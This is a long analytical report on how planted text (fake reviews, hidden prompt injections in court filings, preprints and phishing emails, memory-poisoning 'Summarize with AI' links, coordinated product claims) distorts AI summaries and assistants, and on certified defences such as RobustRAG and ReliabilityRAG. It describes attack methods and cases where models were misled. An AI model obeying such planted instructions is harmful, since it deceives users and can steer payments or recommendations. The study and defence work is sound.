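The results on tone are less exposed to this problem because Zhai and Ching controlled for the average and spread of ratings, the share of five-star reviews, the number of reviews, the category and the page of search results. They averaged the marks Amazon gives each theme, counting positive as 1 and negative as −1. For the paragraphs, they asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the quality a reader would infer, on the same scale as the star ratings.

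The paragraphs for suspect products were 0.11 stars more positive than those for other products with similar ratings. That is a third of the standard deviation of average ratings on Amazon, which are tightly bunched. It is in addition to whatever the fake reviews had already added to the rating. The size of the difference depends on the measure, and the January version reports about 0.15 using a second language model.

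Sellers usually reimburse fake reviewers for buying the product, so fake reviews of expensive products cost more and should be rarer. According to the founder of Fakespot, a company that detected fake reviews, the main buyers of fake reviews sell products for about $15 to $40. If fake reviews cause the difference in tone between Amazon's own products and everyone else's, that difference should disappear among expensive products. Above $100, both it and the difference in theme mentions disappeared.

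This is the study's best evidence that fake reviews are responsible, but it has two weaknesses. Zhai and Ching dropped the controls for category and search page in this test, so the products they compared could differ in both. Cheap products from outside sellers may also differ from Amazon's own in more ways than expensive ones do, since many come from unknown brands, for example. Zhai and Ching call their evidence for a causal link suggestive.

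### Sales after the launch

Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best-selling. Zhai and Ching obtained daily ranks from 2022 to 2024 and compared how they changed after August 2023, using the model

log(rank) = β·(group × after) + product effect + date effect

The product effect removes lasting differences between products, and the date effect removes changes that affect all products, such as Christmas. β is the extra change for one group after the launch. For Amazon's own products, β was 0.11, which would move a product from rank 1,000 to about 1,115. For suspect products, it was −0.23, which would move a product from rank 1,000 to about 794. The uncertainty is large, as the standard errors imply a likely range of 2% to 22% worse for Amazon's products and 6% to 33% better for suspect products.

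The two groups followed similar paths before the launch and diverged afterwards. That rules out a steady trend that began earlier, but not another change around the same time. A new fee for outside sellers or an adjustment to Amazon's search results could shift sales between Amazon and other sellers. The price test can't rule out such a change either because, as Zhai and Ching point out, expensive products compete with cheaper ones whose summaries may be distorted.

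The launch date is also imprecise. O'Sullivan (2023) reports in *Amazon's New AI Tool Will Change the Way We Read Reviews* that Amazon had been testing the feature since the start of that year. If some shoppers already saw summaries in the months counted as "before", the true effect would be larger than the measured one.

How the products were chosen is a more serious concern. Zhai and Ching selected products that appeared near the top of search results in September 2025, then looked back at their sales. A little-known product that bought fake reviews in 2023 and failed anyway would be missing, while one that grew would be included. Amazon's own products were probably more established, so their sales had less room to grow. This selection could produce some of the divergence even if the summaries had no effect. The summaries and the RateBud grades also date from 2025, so nobody knows how positive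 the summaries were when the sales changed.

Independent evidence suggests that summaries can affect sales. Zhai and Ching cite two studies that found higher purchase rates after shopping sites introduced summaries, one of them Wang and Wang (2025), *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*. But a general rise in purchases would not show whether sellers with fake reviews gained more than other sellers.

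A platform such as Amazon could measure whether summaries help products with many suspected fake reviews more than other products by randomly choosing which shoppers see a summary, without having to guess how the algorithm works. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes an experiment of this kind on a car-selling site in Asia, which ran from November 2024 to August 2025 and included a group that saw no summary. It studied how the site labels and frames summaries and did not examine fake reviews.

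### Are summaries simply too positive?

Language models might summarize reviews too favorably even when all the reviews are genuine. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 customer reviews from the preceding year. They scored the tone of each text from −1 to 1 with VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative values assigned to words. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings and hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suggest that developers train models to sound pleasant and helpful, and that the models default to this tone when the reviews provide little information.

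If products with fake reviews also tend to have few reviews, this tendency could make their summaries more positive even if the fakes had no special influence. Zhai and Ching control for the number of reviews, but only as a linear effect, so the difference between 20 and 200 reviews, which may matter a great deal for a summary, is tiny on a scale that runs to a million. But a general tendency toward positive summaries does not explain why the difference between Amazon's products and others disappears above $100.

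The hotel figures themselves probably overstate the problem. VADER converts the total value x of a text's words into a score with the formula

x / √(x² + 15)

so any text with much more praise than criticism scores close to 1. A total of 11 gives 0.94, and four uses of a word like "great" are enough to reach it. Now suppose that 85% of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and the rest score −0.65. Their average is 0.71, exactly the figure in the study. A summary that devoted 85% of its words to praise would represent those reviews fairly and still score well above 0.9. The ceiling also helps to explain why the gap was smallest for the best hotels, whose reviews already score near the top. A fairer test would compare the share of complaints in the summary with their share in the reviews.

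The British consumer organization Which? also found that Tripadvisor's summaries minimized or omitted reports of food poisoning, poor hygiene and sexual harassment at some hotels, according to PhocusWire, a travel industry news site. Tripadvisor disputes this, saying that its summaries draw on both positive and negative reviews from the past 12 months and link to the originals, and that it suppresses summaries for places with reports of serious safety incidents. A search for common themes would miss rare but serious complaints, so the omissions need not come from a preference for praise.

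A test on single reviews found no general shift towards praise. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. Another model labelled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-3.5's summaries were more positive than the original review in 7.9% of cases and more negative in 8.1%. Two Llama models were similarly balanced, while the small Phi-3 model mostly toned reviews down. Most Amazon reviews are positive, so more of them could shift down than up, and the totals could look balanced even if the models tended to soften negative reviews. The models are also old and small. Still, if summaries of many reviews have a strong positive slant, it is probably partly due to how platforms select and combine the reviews.

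### Readers and positive summaries

The same team then tested whether a change of tone affects readers. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the published version of the study, reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers recruited 70 people and showed them either original reviews or summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The 32% is therefore a difference in percentage points, equivalent to a relative increase of about 60%.

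The models had changed the tone with no attacker involved, and the researchers picked examples in which the change was extreme, such as from negative to positive. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* also describes the 84% as the figure for positive summaries. The result therefore doesn't show that AI summaries in general make people buy more, although the headline suggests it does. In the published study, models changed the tone of their source in either direction in 26% of cases on average, and most of those changes were milder than the ones participants saw.

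The experiment does support the last step in Zhai and Ching's argument, that readers act on the tone of a summary, but it can't establish the size of the effect on Amazon. A summary that turns a complaint into praise is a much larger distortion than a tenth of a star, and participants could say they would buy a headlamp without having to pay for it. Each summary in the experiment also replaced a single review, whereas Amazon shoppers see the star rating too and can scroll down to the reviews.

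Shoppers who scroll down to the reviews may notice things that the summary hides. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li distinguish two effects of fake reviews on Amazon: they mislead shoppers about the product, and they make shoppers distrust ratings altogether. Ten reviews that repeat the same phrases might make a reader suspicious. A summary presents that repetition as a common theme, with a count of the reviews that mention it, which looks like corroboration.

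### Checks on who may review

Platforms differ in how easily someone can plant a review. Booking.com and GetYourGuide, which sells tours, accept reviews only from people who booked through them, according to PhocusWire. Tripadvisor doesn't ask for proof of a stay and relies on moderation instead. It rejected or removed more than 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, up from 2 million in 2023. Google says it removes reviews by people who never visited a place and leaves them out of its summaries. Amazon claims to keep fake reviews out of its summaries with machine-learning models, and it blocked 200 million fake reviews in 2022, as O'Sullivan reports.

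Removal counts are a poor guide to how many fakes remain, but Zhai and Ching provide a rough estimate for Amazon. By 2023, Amazon had removed about 36% of the fake reviews that earlier researchers had identified, which left nearly two thirds on the site when the summaries began. Removal also did not reduce the advantage of the fakes that stayed. When Zhai and Ching excluded the removed reviews, the remaining fakes still mentioned 1.9 times as many themes as the genuine reviews.

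Proof of purchase keeps out people who never bought the product, but it does not stop a seller who pays for the purchase. At $15 to $40 each, the 20 fakes in the earlier example would cost $300 to $800 in refunds, plus any payment to the reviewers. The seller recovers part of that as sales revenue. The check works better where the price is high, which is the pattern Zhai and Ching found. It also prevents one person from posting many reviews for free, which commenters in the WARP experiments could do.

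Some platforms also set rules for the summary itself. Booking.com summarizes reviews only for properties with at least 15 text reviews from the past three years, so a few fakes can't dominate the summary of a property with few reviews. GetYourGuide always includes the most common criticism with the praise. That rule would stop planted praise from pushing every complaint out of a summary, however many reviews a seller bought, although a trivial complaint might still replace a serious one.

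## Incident reports of planted text in daily use

Zhai and Ching could only estimate which reviews were fake. Incident reports start from planted text that someone has found, such as in a court filing or an email, and they often identify who put it there. However, they usually don't include an AI's summary of the material containing that text. In the cases below, the only AI answers known to have changed came from attacks staged to demonstrate the problem.

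### Court filings

On 24 July 2026, a man suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court. In tiny white text on a white background, he instructed any AI system reviewing the motion to agree with him and help undo a clerk's earlier decision. Judge Walter Spader noticed that this motion and another filing seemed to have more white space than the plaintiff's others, according to an order quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

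*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the ruling of 6 August at length. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text did not affect its decisions, and Spader penalized the attempt itself. He compared it to a message to the court that the other side cannot see. The plaintiff said he was auditing the court's AI because some orders had consisted only of the word "denied" and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. Spader did not find this credible. The plaintiff had kept hiding messages after the court warned him, and he described this as a joke. He must now file everything on paper.

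The ruling settles whether the text influenced the judge, but not whether it influenced anyone else. The opposing lawyers also received the motion, and the court would have had no way of knowing if they had summarized it with AI.

Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, calls this apparently the first confirmed case in an American court. Spader cited an earlier one from Brazil, where two lawyers had hidden text in a petition to a labour court in Parauapebas to make an AI system contest the petition only superficially and leave their documents unchallenged. Ward describes the court's AI as the target, but contesting a petition is normally the opponent's job, so the lawyers may have been targeting the other side's software. The court noticed the text before it could affect the outcome. Masnick (2026), in *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In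 Court Filings*, reports that the court also fined the lawyers. Masnick adds that when lawyers tried such text on several models, only some of the models pointed it out.

### Preprints with notes to AI reviewers

The best-known cases are in scientific papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 preprints, most of them in computer science. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the web for typical phrases and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten prompts asked only for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three gave the AI an outline for the review that listed impressive strengths and trivial weaknesses. Several prompts were identical word for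 word, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

This kind of search finds only public copies from which the author forgot to remove the note, so the 18 papers are a minimum. Lin points out that the note is most useful during conference review, when the public usually cannot see the submitted file, and that the author can delete it before publication. Lin also searched four preprint servers for other fields and found nothing, so the practice may have been largely confined to computer science at the time.

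One co-author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the note to Nikkei Asia as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. Lin replies that a genuine trap would make the AI write something that exposes its use without helping the author, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 notes asked for praise or acceptance, which makes the defence hard to believe. This doesn't prove that every author meant to cheat, and Lin allows that some may have copied the text without thinking.

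Neither Nikkei Asia nor Lin identifies a review that changed because of a note. An associate professor at South Korea's KAIST called the note in one paper inappropriate and said that the authors would withdraw the paper, which they were due to present at a major machine-learning conference. The paper's acceptance is weak evidence that the note worked, because its reviewers may not have used AI and the conference might have accepted it anyway. Some notes probably reached a model, though. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. Collu and colleagues' test of real notes makes it doubtful that the notes that reached a model had much effect.

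### Emails and imitation websites

Text planted in an email can reach a user's assistant without any request from the user, because the assistant may summarize every message in the inbox automatically. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign that exploits this, analysed by the security company Barracuda. The sample email looked like internal correspondence from a public body and had passed reputation checks. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant. If the reader overlooked the email, the hidden text could lead the assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent.

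Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a fake priority task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, so a single employee who trusted the summary might send money to the attacker.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's article mentions no victim and no assistant that obeyed the text. Barracuda's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025) had already reported malicious instructions in harmless-looking emails. The company sells email security, which gives it unusually good access to such messages and a commercial reason to publicize them.

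Criminals have also planted text on websites. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed AI agents to treat the imitation as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that two of the 26 models Zscaler tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the site legitimate. Neither did so when the genuine site was available for comparison. These results come from Zscaler's tests rather than from anyone the site deceived.

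### "Summarize with AI" links

Many websites now have a button that offers to summarize the page with an AI assistant. Microsoft found that some companies use these buttons to influence what the assistant recommends later. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts for this purpose from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

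In these cases, the planted text is in the link, not in the source. Clicking the button opens the assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants save such information between conversations, so the user may get an accurate summary but then a biased recommendation weeks later.

Unlike the methods described so far, this one puts the planted text in a button's link, so the model receives it as the user's own request. Training a model to put the user's instructions above those in a document would therefore not help. A filter that inspects sources would not help either, since the page may contain nothing suspicious. But users can see the full link by holding the cursor over the button, and they can inspect and delete what their assistant has saved. Microsoft also published search queries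 that companies can use to find these links in their email.

The buttons cost almost nothing to add. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools, including a software package that adds the buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

It is much less clear how well the links work. Microsoft shows an assistant's memory listing an invented website as a trusted source after a click, which confirms the mechanism. But its example of a finance director who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical, and Microsoft reports no real user whose answers changed. It says that the effect varies between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurs in its own assistant, Copilot. The 50 prompts differ in wording, so their number doesn't show how many people received a link or clicked on one.

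### A wristband that did not exist

The clearest case of changed answers comes from China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster. On 15 March 2026, part of its annual consumer-rights programme covered companies that sell generative engine optimization. The programme showed an invented fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement" sensors and other absurd features. According to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after more than a dozen promotional articles were uploaded to a commercial system called Liqing.

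Later accounts disagree about who created the product. Cheng writes that reporters did, whereas China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) credits an industry insider working at CCTV's request. *AI Poisoning* also describes the business as embedding hidden instructions, but by its own account the demonstration relied on fake customer reviews and invented experts. Hidden instructions fit Microsoft's links better than this case, which involved planted claims from coordinated sources, much like the invented reviews in FORGE.

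TechRepublic's *How a Fake Fitness Tracker Became an AI ‘Top Pick’* notes that CCTV did not name the two chatbots, so nobody can check the result. ByteDance said such systems had not affected its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said they had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's answer does not address the problem, since a model that reasons correctly can still reach a false conclusion from false reviews.

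Ordinary users seem to have received the recommendation too. Four days after the broadcast, The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported that over the past week one chatbot had been recommending the Apollo-9 to people who asked for a smart wristband. News coverage of the programme may have contributed, since by then it had spread the name much further than the original articles had.

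The demonstration shows that the method can work on a live service, but television producers have little reason to show the chatbots that ignored the fake product. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often a paying customer would succeed.

The exposé does document the trade well. China Media Project reports that three months of service, sold openly on shopping sites, costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in the past year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. That guarantee is a sales pitch, but the clients' willingness to pay is evidence of demand. The founder of one firm said that businesses all hope others won't do this "even as they themselves do it". Nestaas and colleagues predicted this when they compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

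Attempts to influence AI answers extend beyond shopping. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) quotes an industry executive as saying that listed companies now meet with their publicists and optimization firms before earnings releases to shape the answers investors get from AI systems.

### Posts on supplement forums

In late May 2026, the volunteer moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, restricted posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and forum members discuss injecting some that nobody has tested in human trials. The moderators said companies selling these products were planting posts for AI search engines to find, as 404 Media first reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. They moved the subject into weekly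 discussion threads, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's interviews.

One moderator described campaigns in which an account asks a broad question that many members will want to answer. Once the thread is popular, other accounts mention a brand there. The accounts often have a long history of posts on unrelated subjects, and some belong to real people paid by companies. The moderators recognize these campaigns mostly from experience, and they worry about punishing honest members by mistake.

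The moderators later gave an example, which appears in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone asked for advice about their cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. Once the thread had comments, the same person added a link to the app. The moderators believe that the app's makers were behind the post and that bots wrote some of the comments, and they deleted the thread. They may well be right, but the article contains no proof, and a satisfied customer could have posted the same thing. The article also doesn't identify a chatbot that repeated the recommendation.

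The evidence that companies offer this service is firmer. PPC Land quotes the homepage of RedRover, a firm advertising automated agents that publish blog articles and Reddit posts to influence AI search. The advertisement shows what the firm intends to do, but not which threads it has written in or whether any summary changed as a result. Reddit says that it uses human reviewers and automated tools to remove such content, and that these campaigns can backfire when users notice them.

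### Which attempts come to light

These reports show that people plant text for AI systems, with motives ranging from winning a lawsuit to stealing money. They can't be used to calculate either kind of attack success rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems read the 18 preprints or the phishing emails, and a successful attack would be hard to notice. If planted text made an assistant wrongly call an email urgent, the user would see an ordinary summary and might never learn about the planted text.

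Reports therefore overrepresent crude attempts. The Connecticut plaintiff left suspicious white space in his filings, and the preprints contained phrases that anyone could search for. Large surveys of the web have the same bias. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl for familiar phrases, after which a model and then human reviewers checked the matches. Most of the planted instructions were pranks, experiments, or attempts to promote something or keep AI systems away, and few were sophisticated. Malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

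The survey by Khodayari and colleagues shows how much such a method can shape the results. They found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and that 99% of the instructions told the model to abandon its current task. The second figure is to be expected, because the team searched for phrases that do this. Total counts can also mislead. One website supplied 541 copies of an instruction to treat its pages as the authoritative source on their subject, more than a third of all the instructions meant to influence a reputation.

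Many of these instructions stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions then. The hidden text may persist only because leaving it in place takes no effort, and a site owner who never learns whether it works has no reason to remove it.

A hidden instruction is easy to recognize once someone finds it. White text with instructions for an AI system to praise a paper has few innocent explanations, and the file usually shows who submitted it. Planted claims rarely leave such proof. WARP researcher Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that planted text is hard to distinguish from a real user's comment because people do recommend restaurants to one another. Proving that a claim was planted usually takes evidence from outside the text, such as CCTV's undercover filming or the Social Design Agency's leaked documents.

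Incident reports therefore make planted instructions look like the main problem, but some experiments suggest otherwise. In Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, planted claims changed recommendations more often than hidden instructions did. If the same is true outside the laboratory, the attacks that most often change a summary are also the least likely to appear in an incident report.

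## Proofs of how many planted documents a summary can withstand

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, unlike a test or an incident report. For example, it can cover any text an attacker might put on up to two of the ten pages a model reads. Most such proofs for language models concern systems that process each page separately, so that one page can't affect how the model reads another, and then combine the results. The rule for combining the results determines how many bad ones the system can withstand.

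### Averages, medians and votes

Statisticians measure this tolerance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must falsify to push a result as far as they like. Suppose ten reviews give a laptop's battery life as 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 11 hours. The mean and the median are both 9.5. If a seller changes one of the 11s to 1,000, the mean jumps to 108.4 but the median stays at 9.5. With four false values of 1,000, the median still can't rise above 11, because the two middle values are genuine. A fifth false value would push it above 500. The breakdown point is therefore one in ten for the mean and five in ten for the median.

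For answers in words, the nearest equivalent of a median is a majority vote. If ten sources agree that a park is closed and an attacker replaces k of them, 10 − k votes for "closed" remain, and any other answer gets at most k. "Closed" keeps its majority as long as 10 − k > k, which means the vote can withstand up to four replacements. The attacker needs fewer when the honest sources already disagree. If seven sources support "closed" and three support "open", replacing two of the seven with sources that support "open" produces a tie.

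### Keyword counts in RobustRAG

Votes are harder to count when the model answers freely, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, solve this with a method called RobustRAG (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). One version counts keywords:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
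2. Software extracts the keywords and short phrases from each answer. It counts each of them once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word.
3. The software discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold. With ten answers, the team's settings require a keyword to appear in two of them for short answers and in four for biographies.
4. The model writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing any of the pages.

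One planted page can raise a keyword's count by at most one, so the worst case can be calculated. With k planted pages, keywords that reach the threshold on the honest pages alone always stay, and those more than k below it never get in. The attacker can decide only whether the keywords in between appear. If there are no more than about 15 of those, software can try every combination, have the model write each possible answer and record the worst score. Xiang and colleagues call this score certified, and they record a zero if there are too many combinations to try.

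The other version, which suits longer answers better, combines the pages while the model writes. At each step, the model predicts the next word from each page separately, and software adds up the probabilities. A page can contribute at most 1 to the total for any word. If A and B are the honest pages' totals for the two leading words, k planted pages can't change the choice when

A − B > η + k

where η is the lead that the system requires. When no word has that lead, the model chooses the next word from memory, without using the pages.

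### What the certificates guarantee

The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, given ten pages. One of the ten is always the attacker's planted page, so every run counts as exposed. The two sets of news questions come from the same collection. For biographies, the figures are scores out of 100 that a language model gave the text.

| Task | Model's memory alone | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
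|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 9% | 81% | 71% |
| News questions, free answer | 8% | 71% | 38% |
| General questions, free answer | 30% | 61% | 26% |
| Biographies | 59.4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |

The certified 71% means that for 71 of 100 questions, nothing an attacker could put on one page would have made the answer wrong. The certified share falls to 38% when the model has to phrase the answer itself.

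The memory column is a useful comparison because planted pages can't affect a model that is given no pages, so its ordinary score is also a guaranteed one. By that standard, RobustRAG is very useful for news, which isn't in the model's training data, but Mistral's certified scores on general questions and biographies are lower than its scores from memory. Llama 2 scores lower than Mistral from memory, and its certified scores with RobustRAG are well above its memory scores on both tasks.

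The certified figures are deliberately pessimistic. When the team attacked the keyword version with planted instructions and with planted false text, it answered 72% of the news questions correctly, compared with 5% and 16% for an undefended system. The true worst case for these questions lies between the certified 38% and the observed 72%. A better attack might lower accuracy below 72%, but the certified figure may be too low because the calculation records a zero whenever it becomes too large.

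The guarantee is weaker when the attacker has more control. If the attacker can rewrite any one of the ten pages, instead of adding a page that displaces the lowest-ranked one, certified accuracy on news falls from 71% to 59% for multiple choice and from 38% to 28% for free answers. Certified accuracy for multiple choice is still above 50% with three planted pages but is zero with five, as expected from the voting argument.

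The calculation also requires the correct answer and a clean set of pages. Researchers have both for a benchmark, but a search service doesn't, so it can't use the method to tell a user whether the answer on the screen is guaranteed.

For biographies, the certificate guarantees only an overall quality score of 51 out of 100, and a text could reach that score while containing the attacker's sentence. In the attack experiments, that sentence appeared in 86% to 100% of the undefended Mistral biographies and in none that RobustRAG produced. However, RobustRAG lowers quality when there is no attack. The undefended system scored 78.4, compared with 63.4 for the most robust version of RobustRAG and 71.2 for a less cautious one.

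### The largest set of pages that agree

Reducing a page to keywords discards most of what it contains. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the model's answers from individual pages only to decide which pages to trust, and then lets the model read those pages in full. The model first answers the question from each page, and the system drops pages that don't contain an answer. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked pages.

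If three honest pages report that the park is closed and two pages come from the ticket seller, the largest consistent set is the three honest pages. If there are two of each, the ranking breaks the tie, and the seller wins because one of its pages is the top result.

Shen and colleagues prove that the method selects exactly the honest pages if they are the majority, the classifier never errs, all honest pages agree, and every planted page contradicts every honest one. The honest pages then form a consistent set containing more than half of all pages. Any consistent set that includes a planted page can't include an honest one, so it must be smaller.

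The team also proves a result for classifiers that make errors. The chance of selecting a planted page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows, if at most a fifth are planted and the classifier's errors are rare and independent. The permitted rate of false alarms between honest pages is μ/m, where m is the number of honest pages and μ is a constant below ½. With μ at ¼, that is about 3% for 8 honest pages and 0.6% for 40, so the classifier has to be more accurate for longer lists. The team's classifier is wrong on about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. Those rates include other kinds of error, but they make it doubtful that the theorem applies. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent, because a planted page that fools the classifier when paired with one honest page will probably fool it again when paired with another that gives the same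 answer.

Simulations give a better idea of how the method performs on short lists. When the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed up to 40% of real contradictions, the method almost never selected a planted page until about 3 of 10 pages, or 7 of 20, were planted. However, the simulated errors were also independent. In an experiment with real text, planting four of ten pages reduced accuracy on news questions to about 52%, although a perfect classifier would have excluded all four. The accuracy of RobustRAG's keyword version fell to 26% in the same test.

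With a single planted instruction among ten pages, ReliabilityRAG lost little. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | News: no attack | News: first page planted | News: last page planted | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: first page planted | Biographies: last page planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
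| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The biographies are the closest thing in either study to a summary, and ReliabilityRAG kept almost all of their quality. The comparison with RobustRAG is somewhat tilted in ReliabilityRAG's favor, because Shen and colleagues tested only RobustRAG's keyword version, not the one meant for longer texts. They also used only 50 biographies, and the planted instructions were short and generic. They note that contradiction classifiers are trained on pairs of sentences and may struggle with several paragraphs that make many claims.

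Letting the model read the selected pages together brings back a risk that RobustRAG avoids. A planted page could look harmless when the model reads it alone and take effect only alongside others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this.

For longer lists, the method draws 20 random pairs of pages, favouring high-ranked ones, and treats each pair as a single source. If planted pages hold 10% of the total weight, there is about a 98% chance that at least half of the pairs contain no planted pages. With the team's weights for 50 pages, the first page holds 10% and the last ten together hold 1%, so an attacker gains far more from one top result than from ten low ones.

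The measured protection at the top was much weaker than in that calculation. In a test with Mistral-7B, a planted page in first place was selected for 61% of the news questions, compared with under 1% for a page in last place. A likely cause is that pages without an answer were removed. On average, only 26% of the pages for these questions contained the correct answer, so the planted page competed with far fewer pages than the 50 on the list.

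### Later proofs and their assumptions

The guarantees of more recent methods depend just as heavily on their assumptions. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a separate open model read the question with each page, and measures how the page changes that model's internal state. It then finds the centre of these measurements, using a version of the median for points in many dimensions, and treats pages far from the centre as suspect. Quan and colleagues prove that the method removes every planted page if honest pages are the majority, lie close together and lie far enough from the planted ones. The last condition assumes much of what a user would want proved, and they acknowledge that some false pages may not meet it.

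*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far planted pages can move the vector that represents the combined text, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The method works with small groups of pages and needs more than half of the possible groups to be clean, meaning free of planted pages. Ten pages form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two pages are planted but only 21 if three are. With pairs, the method therefore withstands two planted pages, whereas a unanimous vote withstands four. The method did well in practice. On one benchmark with 20% of the retrieved texts planted, its accuracy was 71% and the attack succeeded in 1% of exposed runs.

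A guarantee can also be valid and nearly worthless. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, filter out texts with unusual wording or a suspiciously close match to the question. They assume that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the remaining k texts are honest, and derive

accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−ck), with c = ⅓(½ − x)²x

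where x is the share of texts that are planted and get past the filters. The value of c is largest when x is 1/6. Even then, the formula guarantees only 6% accuracy with ten texts. It guarantees nothing at all as x approaches zero, where the system should be safest. The filters may still work well, but the theorem adds almost no evidence that they do.

### Counting pages instead of attackers

All these limits concern the number or share of bad pages, which is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. If someone adds a short comment to a trusted page, as in the WARP experiments, the whole page counts as planted in the proof. The model reads the comment together with the article, and the resulting answer gets a full vote. Someone who could post on all the user-generated pages in Luo and Chen's sample would control more than two of the top ten results on average, over twice the number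 of bad pages in RobustRAG's main results.

Xiang's and Shen's teams both argue that search engines make it hard for an attacker to place many pages near the top of the results. This is plausible for popular questions but much less so in a data void. On a review site, one person with many accounts can outnumber the real customers of an obscure product.

These methods help the attacker once most of the pages are planted. If six of ten pages are planted and agree with one another, ReliabilityRAG with a perfect classifier keeps those six and removes the four honest ones. An undefended model would have received all ten and might have mentioned the disagreement.

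Treating agreement as a warning sign creates the opposite problem. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar pages and removes groups that look coordinated. The paper acknowledges that honest pages with closely related content can look coordinated too, so the method may remove them by mistake. An example would be several newspapers carrying the same agency report.

### The two reviews that mention overheating

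A summary makes many claims, and some of the most important may have only one or two sources, whereas many pages repeat the single answer to a question such as which mountain is highest. Suppose that two of ten genuine reviews of a power bank report that its battery overheats. A rule that ignores any claim with fewer than three supporting reviews stops an attacker from inserting a claim with two planted reviews, but it also removes the overheating warning.

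To keep out a claim made only by k planted reviews, the summarizer must set its threshold to at least k + 1 supporting reviews. If it reads a fixed number of reviews, the planted ones may also displace k of the reviews that support a genuine claim. That claim then needs 2k + 1 supporting reviews before the attack to be guaranteed a place in the summary.

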